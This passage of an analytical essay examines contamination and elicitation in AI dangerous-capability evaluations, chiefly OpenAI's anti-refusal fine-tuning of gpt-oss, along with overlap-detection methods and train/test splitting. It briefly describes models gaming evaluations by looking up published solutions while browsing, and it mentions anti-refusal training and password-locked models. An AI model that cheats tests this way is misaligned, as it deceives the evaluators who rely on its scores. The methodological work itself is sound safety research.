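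The biology data is the addition most likely to have caused contamination, but it raised scores very little. It added 2.6 points on ProtocolQA, which is about three questions, and 1.1 points on TroubleshootingBench, about half a question. On the Tacit Knowledge test, where the training data came from the same supplier and covered the same subject, it added 0.3 points. If a fifth of ProtocolQA had leaked and the model had answered 80% of those questions correctly, its score would have risen by about 11 points, according to the inflation formula.

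So the biology data probably inflated these scores by no more than a few points, unless it also made the model worse at everything else. This doesn't rule out overlap between the training data and the tests, because short runs of reinforcement learning on test questions seem to raise scores only a little.

Comparing the stages can't reveal anything gpt-oss learned earlier, since every version of the model would share it. Pretraining probably did not include the ProtocolQA questions themselves, because LAB-Bench, which includes them, came out in July 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. But it may well have included the protocols the questions are based on.

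Contamination also wouldn't threaten OpenAI's main finding, because if overlap had inflated the 28.2%, the true score would be even further below the experts'. The more serious worry is that an attacker could have reached a higher score than OpenAI did.

Wallace and colleagues give reasons to take this worry seriously. Besides the small training sets, they mention that many dangerous capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might raise scores more than reinforcement learning did. But when they gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology in its pretraining data, it did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests. That suggests restoring the missing biology would not have produced quick gains, though nobody tried it on gpt-oss.

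### Two descriptions of one expert baseline

OpenAI reports an expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA in both its paper and its model card, but describes it as the 80th-percentile score in the paper and as the "consensus" baseline in the model card, where the median expert scores 42%. For the multiple-choice Tacit Knowledge test, OpenAI calculated the consensus by scoring the answer that most experts chose. This score can be higher than most individual scores because the experts' separate mistakes partly cancel out. ProtocolQA has no answer options, so it is less clear what a consensus would be.

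The confusion doesn't change the conclusion about gpt-oss, whose 28.2% is below even the median expert's score, but it could change the conclusion about a better model. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the trained gpt-oss scored 75.7%, which is above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but below the consensus score of 80%, so whether it beat the experts depends on the baseline.

The description of the 54% also matters when using the new test, which has unpublished protocols, to check whether models memorised ProtocolQA. If they had memorised much of it, we would expect their scores to fall more than the experts' on the new test. If 54% is the 80th percentile, the experts' mark fell by 17.6 points, to 36.4%, while the trained gpt-oss fell by only 2.5 points and o3 by 7.0. This argues against heavy memorisation, but the evidence is weak because the two tests contain different kinds of errors and different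 people took them. The 36.4% also comes from only 12 experts, so it depends on about the third- or fourth-best score. If 54% is a consensus, the two expert figures are not comparable.

### The cybersecurity split

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues separated training from testing more clearly, using different groups of public CTF challenges for each. The challenges came from competitions such as CSAW, SekaiCTF and Google CTF.

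| Material | Use |
|---|---|
| High school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges, 264 in all | Training |
| Cybench, without the challenges that overlapped with the other sets | Validation set, to decide when to stop |
| Professional challenges | Final test |
| Five simulated computer networks ("cyber ranges") | Final test |

The model card gives no collegiate score for the trained model because that model had trained on the collegiate challenges. For the biology half of the study, Wallace and colleagues name no validation set equivalent to Cybench. They decided to build the o3 exercises after early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts at finding errors in protocols. Test results therefore influenced the choice of training data. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a model's highest capability, but it means that ProtocolQA was not strictly held out.

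The cybersecurity split has gaps too. The paper says OpenAI dropped "a few" overlapping challenges from Cybench, but doesn't say exactly how many or how OpenAI found them. It also doesn't describe any search for overlap between the training challenges and the professional ones, although both came from the same pool. An in-house expert had sorted the challenges by difficulty, but challenges of different difficulty can rely on the same trick. The professional challenges were also public, so gpt-oss's pretraining data may have included published solutions to some of them.

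Training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error and left it 3 points below o3's. The gain was so small that contamination from the 264 training challenges cannot have changed the result much. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without help. The paper implies that hints allowed some successes, but the model card reports none.

OpenAI's choice of training challenges could have made the score too low, because an attacker can also train on professional challenges. The training set covered cryptography well but had no examples of zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't yet know about. However, most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues observed had little to do with security knowledge, so more CTF challenges might not have fixed them. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising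 approaches.

They also tried to raise the score by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and by having it choose the best of several actions at each step of a task. Neither method added more than four points. From repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

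### What the comparison with rival models can support

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues first concluded that the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they add that the net new harm from the release is limited. The table shows the underlying scores, as percentages, on three of OpenAI's tests. The rival models were tested without a browser.

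| Model | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, fully trained, with browser | 28.2 | 25.7 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 22.1 | 16.7 | 67.8 |

The most obvious flaw is that only gpt-oss had elicitation training. An attacker could train the other models too, so the table understates their capabilities and overstates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it strengthens their conclusion, because the real lead would be even smaller. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing, as a partial substitute for training the other models.

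Contamination in competing models would cause the opposite error. After the release, commentators suspected that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks, because it did worse than o4-mini on some private and unusual tests. Others replied that developers of competing open models had probably done the same. These were impressions, but such tuning would matter for marginal risk even if it didn't target the danger tests, because practice with similar questions can raise scores on those tests too.

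A measured score is what an attacker could reach, minus any shortfall in elicitation, plus any inflation from contamination. Subtracting the rival's score from the new model's gives:

measured lead = real lead + (new model's inflation − rival's inflation) + (rival's shortfall − new model's shortfall)

OpenAI's argument about untrained rivals covers only one error, which is that a rival may score lower than it could with training. This makes gpt-oss's lead look larger than it is. The lead looks smaller than it is if a rival's score is inflated or if OpenAI's training didn't bring out gpt-oss's full ability. Nobody has measured these three errors, so it isn't clear whether the lead is overstated or understated overall.

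Suppose a new model called Elm can answer 40% of the questions on a dangerous capability test, and its best public rival can answer 30% without having seen any of them in training. If a fifth of the test has leaked into the rival's training data, and the rival answers 80% of those questions correctly, its score is (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 80) = 40%, the same as Elm's. Elm's developer concludes that releasing Elm would add nothing, although Elm is really 10 points better.

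The lead can shrink even when both models have seen the same leaked questions. If Elm also answers 80% of them correctly, it scores 48% and leads by 8 points instead of 10. In general, if a share c of the test has leaked to both models and they do equally well on that share, only the other questions contribute to the lead, so the measured lead is (1 − c) times the real one. If both models have memorised the whole test, they get the same score whatever their real abilities.

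If contamination had hidden part of gpt-oss's lead, the lead should be larger on unpublished tests. The results are mixed. The trained gpt-oss was 4.4 points ahead of the best rival on ProtocolQA, whose questions are public, and 7.3 points ahead on the unpublished TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues report that the TroubleshootingBench lead is statistically significant, but the difference between the two leads is small for tests of this size. On the Tacit Knowledge test, also unpublished, gpt-oss led Kimi K2 by only 1.1 points. On SecureBio's tests, the trained gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, but SecureBio finished testing before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

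OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and below the experts at troubleshooting is therefore more reliable than its finding about marginal risk. Contamination in rival models cannot affect a comparison with human experts, but it can affect every later comparison between models, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. That baseline is rising quickly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches closed models released four months earlier on a set of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. If the rivals' scores are inflated, the risk added by each release will also look smaller than it is.

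## How can overlap be found and kept out?

OpenAI didn't say how it found the Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other gpt-oss sets. The usual way to find overlap is to search the training data for anything that resembles a test item, which requires a rule for what counts as a match. A narrow rule misses paraphrases, while a broad one also removes papers and protocols that an attacker would use.

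### Matching words and characters

The simplest search checks whether any run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test item also appears in the training data. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, describe a search engine for very large text collections and a score that allows for partial matches:

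1. Take the 50 characters that follow the start of each word in the item, stopping when fewer than 50 remain.
2. Search the training data for each of these strings.
3. Divide the number of strings found by the total number of strings.

They call an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more.

Suppose the full yeast question is: "A student spreads baker's yeast on nutrient plates, keeps the plates at 60 °C for two days and finds no colonies. Which step should the student change?" This question contains 15 runs of 13 words and 20 strings of 50 characters. An invented source paragraph might read: "Baker's yeast grows well on nutrient plates at about 30 °C, and colonies appear within two days. Temperatures near 60 °C kill the cells." The table shows what the two searches find, depending on which text is in the training data.

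| Text in the training data | 13-word runs found | 50-character score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 15 of 15 | 100% (dirty) |
| Copy with "60°C" for "60 °C" | 1 of 15 | 55% (suspicious) |
| The earlier paraphrase about *S. cerevisiae* | 0 of 15 | 0% (clean) |
| Source paragraph | 0 of 15 | 0% (clean) |

The missing space breaks every run that crosses it. A developer who removes any document with a single matching run would still catch that copy, but one who requires 30% of the runs to match would miss it. Giving both texts the same spacing, capitals and punctuation before the search prevents such misses. But Infini-gram mini looks only for exact, case-sensitive matches. Standardizing the text also doesn't help catch the source paragraph, which contains the answer but shares at most three words in a row with the question.

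Xu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text for benchmark questions and rated 27.7% of a sample of MMLU questions dirty, meaning that the search found matching text. The search covers only the question or the passage it refers to, because answers are often too short to identify an item, so a dirty rating doesn't prove that the answer leaked. To check for answers, they had a language model examine the matching documents for all the benchmarks they had searched for. In the first collection, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their answers exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In a web crawl from early 2025, 30.2% of dirty items appeared without an answer. Between 1% and 3% of dirty ratings were false alarms on very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a list of unrelated sentences.

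A developer can also check whether a test is on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions. The search flagged a question if the top five results contained both more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer, word for word. It flagged 13.8% of the questions. Requiring the answer excludes pages that merely cover the same topic, though a one-word answer could still appear by chance. This check is unsuitable for private tests because it sends the questions to a search company.

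### False matches from answer options

A search for shared runs of words can flag different multiple-choice questions as copies, because tests often reuse the same options. Yang and colleagues give the example of two algebra questions from MMLU that each ask whether two statements are true. The statements differ, but both questions offer "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True" in the same order. With the letters A to D, the options are 12 words long, so a search for 10-word runs matches the two questions.

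Such errors were common in their experiment, which used 100 matching pairs and 100 random pairs of questions from each of three MMLU subjects. They report an F1 score, which combines missed matches and false ones:

F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches)

When the matching pairs were exact copies, the 10-word search scored 0.816 on US history. A search for identical text can't miss an exact copy, so the score equals 200 / (200 + false matches). That means about 45 of the 100 random pairs were falsely matched. The same calculation gives about 16 false matches in algebra.

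A dangerous capability test has the same weakness if many of its questions offer "the incubation temperature was too high" as an option. A developer who deletes every matching training example would lose useful troubleshooting exercises that have nothing else in common with the test. Comparing only the question text avoids most of these errors.

### Comparing meaning

A developer can look for paraphrases using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can flag pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. This should find the yeast paraphrase, since *S. cerevisiae* is the scientific name for baker's yeast. The source paragraph would probably also be close to the question, along with many other passages about growing yeast.

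The similarity threshold is hard to set. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions because they all look rather alike. Questions about growing microbes probably look alike too.

Their own method avoids relying on a threshold alone:

1. For each test item, use embeddings to find the k most similar training items.
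2. Show each of these to a strong language model together with the test item, and ask whether it is a reworded version.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|
| 10-word runs | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from an English model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
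| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The two-step method produced no false matches, so its scores imply that it missed roughly 6 to 11 of every 100 English paraphrases. A real dataset would be harder to check because it contains many questions that resemble a test item but aren't the same.

Yang and colleagues also ran the method on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model had written. The set contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, probably by accident. The protocols in which o3 planted errors for gpt-oss could have picked up test material in the same way.

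That search used k = 1, which is enough to show that a test item has a duplicate but not to remove every duplicate. If CodeAlpaca contained three versions of one problem, deleting the closest would leave two. Elicitation datasets are small enough for a much larger k. With Alder's 200 questions and k = 50, the judge would make only 10,000 comparisons.

The judge would probably not flag the source paragraph, because it isn't a reworded question. To find source material, the developer has to ask the judge a different question, such as whether the passage contains the information needed to answer the item. Labeling those passages is better than deleting them automatically, because the developer can then train with and without them.

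Some cases require judgement even when a person checks them. Yang and colleagues found a problem in the GSM-8K training set that differs from one in the test set only in the names and ages of the people. They leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination.

### Reflection's procedure for Beam

Beam's technical report describes current practice in unusual detail, although it covers the model's ordinary training and not a dangerous capability test. For pretraining, Reflection removed any document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any test or validation item. The percentage is a share of the item's runs, so a copied question counts in full however long the document is.

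This rule is weak for short questions. A 30-token question has 18 runs of 13 tokens, and changing one token near the middle breaks 13 of them. The remaining 5 are 28% of the total, just under the limit.

For later training, Reflection compared overlapping runs of seven characters. It divided the number of distinct runs that two texts share by the number that appear in either, a measure called Jaccard similarity:

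J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It excluded a training item if its similarity to a test item was at least 0.80. The limit between two training items was 0.95. The copy of the yeast question with one space missing has a similarity of about 0.91 to the original, so the 0.80 limit would catch it. But if an exact copy of the question appeared in a document of 3,000 characters, the similarity would be only about 0.05, because the rest of the document lowers the score.

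Comparing every pair of texts would take too long, so the program first reduces each text to a short signature and compares only texts whose signatures partly match. According to Reflection, this step can miss some pairs above the limit, and the measure itself can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents. A developer preparing elicitation data could run both of Reflection's checks, since the first catches questions embedded in longer texts and the second catches small edits. Finding paraphrases would still require the two-step method.

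For programming tasks, Reflection also excluded any training task with the same identity or code change as a held-out task. A similar check would work for CTF challenges, because the competition, year and challenge name identify a challenge even when someone has rewritten its description.

### Marker strings

Some benchmark authors put a long random string, called a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. Braun considers canaries effective but notes that the authors have to plan them before publishing the test.

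A canary string marks only the file that contains it. Someone who posts the yeast question on a forum will copy the question without the string, and a paraphrase or translation won't include it either. Questions that come from existing exams or protocols may have been online without a canary for years before the benchmark existed. A model that can't complete the string may therefore still have seen the test questions. Conversely, a model may have learned the string from an article about the benchmark that quotes none of the questions.

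Canaries are still worth adding to a developer's own test files, because they make it easy to notice when somebody has put a whole file into the training folder by mistake.

### Inspecting only the trained model

A developer who fine-tunes another company's model usually can't search its pretraining data, and neither can an outsider who has only the weights. Several methods test the model itself for signs of contamination, but the results Braun reviews are discouraging.

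Some methods test whether a text was in the training data by checking whether the model assigns it unusually high probability. Duan and colleagues tested several of them on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they did barely better than chance. Some other studies had reported better results, but their texts from inside and outside the training data came from different periods. Das and colleagues showed that a program could distinguish such texts well by their wording alone, without using the model.

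Oren and colleagues compared the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. If the published order gets a clearly higher probability, the model was probably trained on the benchmark file. The test can't detect paraphrases or questions that appeared separately in the training data. It would also miss most leaks in elicitation training, because developers normally shuffle the examples.

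Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal activity. Guessing would rank an item the model had seen above one it hadn't 50% of the time. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, the classifier did so 54.0% of the time when the model had seen one copy of the item and 51.9% when it had seen two.

Braun tried to improve on this approach. In simulations without contamination, a simple version raised a false alarm in 3% to 99% of runs, depending on the size of the control set. A corrected version worked well in simulations but detected no contamination in real models that had trained on one or two copies of test items. The only result that looked significant had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty of the correction.

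Heavy contamination is easier to detect, as when Qwen2.5 completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. But Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on reworded items won't complete the originals. A positive result from these methods can therefore be useful, but a negative one is very weak evidence that there was no overlap.

### Blocking answers on the web

A model that can browse may find the test answers online even if its training data is clean. This is a particular problem during reinforcement learning, because a program rewards correct answers however the model obtained them. If the model succeeds by looking up the solution, training makes it more likely to do so again.

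Many CTF challenges have published solutions, so Wallace and colleagues blocked web pages in two ways when they trained gpt-oss. They had o3 search the web for domains with write-ups or source code for the challenges, repeated the search a few times, and blocked every domain it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's secret string or its name, except where the name was a common security term.

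They saw no cheating, but these controls were barely tested. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. A model that searched more often might have found a write-up on a site that o3 had missed.

In biology tests with browsing, OpenAI blocked a list of domains, used a classifier to flag possible cheating in the browsing records, and had people review every flagged case. Filtering pages by content is harder in biology than in CTFs because a CTF's secret string appears almost nowhere except in solutions, while the answer to a protocol question may be as ordinary as "use a lower temperature". Blocking a whole site, as OpenAI did with protocols.io, is safer, but it takes away a resource an attacker would have.

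For Beam's web-search training, Reflection blocked URLs that matched known patterns for places where answers appear, including datasets, papers and blogs. A second filter blocked any page where it found approximate matches for both the question and its answer, so it can catch copies on unlisted sites. Reflection also removed questions that a model could answer without searching.

### Answers found during tests

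When a model finds an answer during the test, CAISI calls it solution contamination, and researchers who study web-browsing agents call it search-time contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured it on six medical tests. They recorded every search by Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, and had a language model judge whether the pages it opened revealed the answer. The last two columns of the table compare the agent's provisional answers just before and just after it opened a page judged to reveal the answer. A missing answer counts as wrong, which makes the "before" figures look worse than they are.

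| Test | Questions | Answer found online | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19.3% | 79.5% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The true shares are probably a little higher. When people checked the judge's results on Medbullets, they found no false positives, but the judge had missed one leak in six.

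Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination inflated scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions for which no benchmark-related page came up. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can explain at most 2 points of that difference.

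MedMCQA had far more leaks. The agent's final answers were right on about 95% of the questions whose answers it had found and 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leak added about 2.4 points by the inflation formula. The effect is small because the agent was good at the test even without the leak. If it would have scored 28% without the leak, about what gpt-oss scored on ProtocolQA, the same leak would have added about 16 points.

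A list of the pages an agent visited is weak evidence of cheating unless someone reads the pages. When a dataset or exam site appeared in the search results, the agent did better than on other questions in four tests and worse in two. Finding the question without its answer didn't reliably help either. Han and colleagues (2025) had earlier looked only for visits to Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets. That method would miss answers on other sites and flag some harmless visits.

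Commercial agents have the same problem. On 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer in 60 cases. However, it scored 97% without searching and only 99% with it. Another agent, Valyu, found no MedQA answers, perhaps because it searches selected sources such as PubMed. But on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

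Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents instead of the open web. For a danger test, the developer could fill the collection with papers and protocols that an attacker might use, then remove every page that contains a test question. Valyu's result suggests that some of the remaining papers would still contain answers. Finding one counts as cheating if an attacker with a different problem could not have found an equally useful paper.

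## How should training and test material be divided?

Searching training data finds overlap that is already there. A developer can prevent much of it by deciding what belongs to the test before collecting anything to train on. The work has five steps, in this order:

1. Write down what data and budget the imagined attacker has.
2. Fix the test and lock it away.
3. Group the questions by what they share, and keep each group on one side of the split.
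4. Choose settings with a separate validation set.
5. Open the held-out test once.

### What the attacker has

The statement about the attacker should list the material they could get, their computing budget, their tools and their time. It has to be written before anyone sees the scores, because people will be tempted to revise it afterwards. For example, a developer who sees a high score could decide that no real attacker would have found the relevant papers.

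Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compares such a statement to the pre-analysis plans used in medicine and economics, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see any results. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. Large-scale malicious fine-tuning falls in the fourth of five money levels, $1 million to $10 million, which fits the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. Evaluators should then match their elicitation effort to the attacker, using prompts alone for someone with basic skill and fine-tuning for an expert.

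That rule needs to change for open-weight models. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and knows only consumer chatbots. This person couldn't fine-tune a large model, which Tse and colleagues note takes substantial computing power and expertise, but could download a version that a better-equipped group had trained and published. So the training budget should match that of the best-equipped group likely to publish a version, while the test should cover whatever the person downloading it needs help with. For the lone microbiologist, Zhang suggests testing planning more than knowledge, because the attacker already knows the subject.

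### Locking the test

To lock a test, the developer finalizes the questions, scoring rules, threshold and planned analysis, then gives them to a custodian outside the training team. The custodian can record a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them.

If the training data came first, the people writing the test questions might draw on the same documents. The developer would then have to delete the overlapping questions, and the remaining ones could be harder or easier than the full set, as happened with Birch. When the test comes first, the developer can delete any overlapping material from the training data instead.

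The custodian also searches for overlap and tells the training team which files to remove or label. That list gives the team clues about the test's topics, so it is better to send it once than after every change to the data.

Writing the plan down in advance is called preregistration, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for doing it in AI evaluations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains why it matters more now. Trying another configuration of an AI agent takes so little effort that searching through configurations can become routine, and readers of the final result seldom see how many were tried.

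### Splitting by group

For example, an expert might write five questions about each of eight harmless, invented school protocols. Each question would describe one mistake and ask what went wrong.

| Protocol | Organism | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Growing yeast on plates | Baker's yeast | A |
| Collecting gas from yeast in sugar water | Baker's yeast | B |
| Making yoghurt from a starter | Yoghurt bacteria | B |
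| Extracting DNA from strawberries | Strawberry | C |
| Separating leaf pigments on paper | Spinach | C |
| Testing potato for an enzyme | Potato | D |
| Sprouting cress at different temperatures | Cress | E |
| Counting the heartbeats of water fleas | Water flea | F |

Suppose the developer of an imaginary model, Fir, randomly picks 20 of the 40 questions for training and tests on the other 20. If the training set includes the question about refrigerated yeast plates and the test set includes the one about plates at 60 °C, Fir will already have been trained on which temperature yeast needs.

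This will happen with nearly every protocol. A test question escapes only if all four of its companions also land in the test half, and the chance of that is

(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.047

With a random split, about 19 of the 20 test questions will be about a protocol that also appears in training. If Fir correctly answers 60% of questions about protocols it has practised and 40% of questions about new ones, it will score 59%. Putting four whole protocols into training and four into the test gives 40%, which is the better estimate for a protocol Fir hasn't seen.

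Splitting by protocol still leaves looser links between training and test material. The plates and the gas experiment both depend on the temperature yeast prefers, so they belong in the same group. The gas experiment and the yoghurt come from the same textbook, whose author may explain temperature in the same words both times. Grouping protocols that share either kind of link puts the first three in one group and the two from textbook C in another, and leaves the other three ungrouped.

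This method would put every item in one group if it were applied without limit. If one person had written all 40 questions, for example, a rule against training and test questions sharing an author would make a split impossible. The developer therefore has to decide which links are most likely to give answers away. A shared fact is more likely to do so than a shared author, who mostly influences style. For CTF challenges, a shared software flaw matters most, then a shared competition, then a shared author. OpenAI instead split by difficulty for gpt-oss. A random split is safe only when the items are unrelated, like the facts that Deeb and Roger used.

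### The validation set

The validation set needs its own groups. If it shares protocols with the training data, its score will keep rising while the model memorises those protocols, and the developer will stop training too late. If it shares protocols with the test, every choice the developer makes with it will be partly fitted to the test. Of the eight protocols, the yeast and yoghurt group could be used for training, potato and cress for validation, and the rest for the test.

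Government testing bodies have published proportions for a similar split. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three sets with no items in common. Evaluators would explore by hand with two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

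For elicitation training, reserving only 20% to 30% of the benchmark makes the final test too small. Alder has 200 questions, so the test would have only 40 to 60, and a score of 46% would have a margin of error of 13 to 15 percentage points either way. Most of the material for elicitation training comes from outside the benchmark, so the developer can reserve most of the benchmark for the final test. With 50 questions for validation and 150 for the test, the margin is 8 points.

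### How a test leaks through use

A developer can contaminate a score even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose Alder's developer trains ten versions on different mixtures of data, runs each on the 200 questions and reports the best score. Suppose also that every version would get 46% of new questions right. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The reported score would be about 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.5% that 20 leaked answers produced. With a hundred versions, it would be nearly 55%.

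These figures are upper estimates because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores vary less than independent results would. If only a quarter of the variance were specific to each version, the inflation would be half as large, about 2.7 points for ten versions. That would still close most of the gap between Alder and the experts' 50%.

An attacker will also train several versions and keep the best, but that does not justify the practice. The attacker's choice improves the result only if it reflects real differences between the versions, and a version that scored well on Alder's 200 questions by luck would have no advantage on a different problem.

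A developer who reads a model's wrong answers learns more about the test than one who sees only the score. If the developer notices that Alder keeps missing questions about enzymes stored too warm and buys exercises on storing enzymes, the new data fits that test even though nobody copied any of it. Reusing settings can carry the same problem from one model to the next, since a data mixture that scored best on last year's test has an advantage if that test is used again this year.

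Opening the test only once prevents all of this, but some runs fail for trivial reasons. METR (2024) allows evaluators to repair these "spurious" failures even at test time, such as when a program cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses or submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of time. A failure counts as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and fix it, and the same fix would work on nearly any task. Correcting a misunderstanding about enzymes would not qualify. METR also warns that reruns and exclusions must not be used to lower the total score, since an evaluator who wants a reassuring result could discard the successes.

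A developer who expects to release several models can divide the locked questions into blocks, by group, and open one block for each release. Each result is then less precise, because it rests on fewer questions. A block of 100 questions gives a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with less than 6 for all 300 questions together.

### A strict run and a permissive run

After splitting the questions, a developer still has to decide whether to train on the papers and protocols behind them. A developer who can afford it should train once with this source material (the permissive run) and once without it (the strict run). Both runs should exclude the test questions and any copies or paraphrases of them. Everything else should be the same, including the amount of text. The developer can replace the source material in the strict run with other documents from the same field, so that a lower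 score doesn't merely reflect less training.

Suppose the threshold is 40%, the strict run scores 28%, and the permissive run scores 33%. The permissive score is more reassuring, because that model was trained on the papers behind the questions and still scored below the threshold. The developer should ask whether 33% is far enough below 40% to rule out luck. Tse and colleagues want the capability levels that trigger further action to be set more conservatively for open weights than for closed models, which is a reason to require a wide margin.

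If the runs score 45% and 52%, both are above the threshold, so the source papers can't explain why the model crossed it. The model may have seen the test in pretraining, which can be checked with newly written questions, or learned a trick that suits the test's format, which can be checked with questions in another format. If neither explains the score, the model's capability is above the threshold, and the 7-point difference between the runs doesn't affect the decision.

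Cedar's scores of 30% and 50% lie on either side. The decision now depends on whether an attacker could find papers as useful for their own task as the source papers were for the test. A third run, on papers chosen by people who haven't seen the questions, would help answer that. Without that run, the permissive score is the safer basis for the decision.

If the strict score is higher than the permissive one, the cause is most likely chance or a training run that went badly. Evaluators should repeat the training with different random seeds before interpreting either score.

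The strict score can overstate what an attacker could reach if the test questions were in the model's pretraining data, or if a real attacker has less skill than the developer. It is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound. The permissive score is not a guaranteed upper bound either.

The permissive score can be too low if the developer trained the model badly. Casper and colleagues point out that the result of a fine-tuning attack depends heavily on the contents of the dataset, as well as on the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm. Trying every combination is impractical, and nobody yet knows which ones can safely be skipped. Attackers also have methods besides fine-tuning, such as merging the model with another one. The blog post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and I don't see how to avoid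 that.

A low strict score is especially suspect if the exclusion rule removed the best examples of how to do the task. *The Elicitation Game* reports tests on password-locked models, some of them further protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning was the best way to reveal what the models could do, and on the circuit-broken models, only fine-tuning and anti-refusal training worked. The paper recommends that evaluators without good demonstrations fall back on anti-refusal training, so the strict run should always include it.

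METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model, to see whether the evaluation recovers the full score without the password.

### How many questions are enough?

For a score p on n questions, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 52 questions and a score of 36%, this gives 36 ± 13 points, or 23% to 49%. TroubleshootingBench has three questions for each of its 52 protocols, but OpenAI compared models with experts on only one question per protocol, with a threshold of 36.4%. If the threshold is treated as exact, a model would have to score about 26% or less on those 52 questions for a developer to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is below the threshold. The trained gpt-oss scored 25.7%, which is just low enough. Narrowing the interval to ± 5 points would take about 350 questions.

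Comparing two groups of questions takes more. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the model does better on questions that overlap with its training data than on clean ones. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

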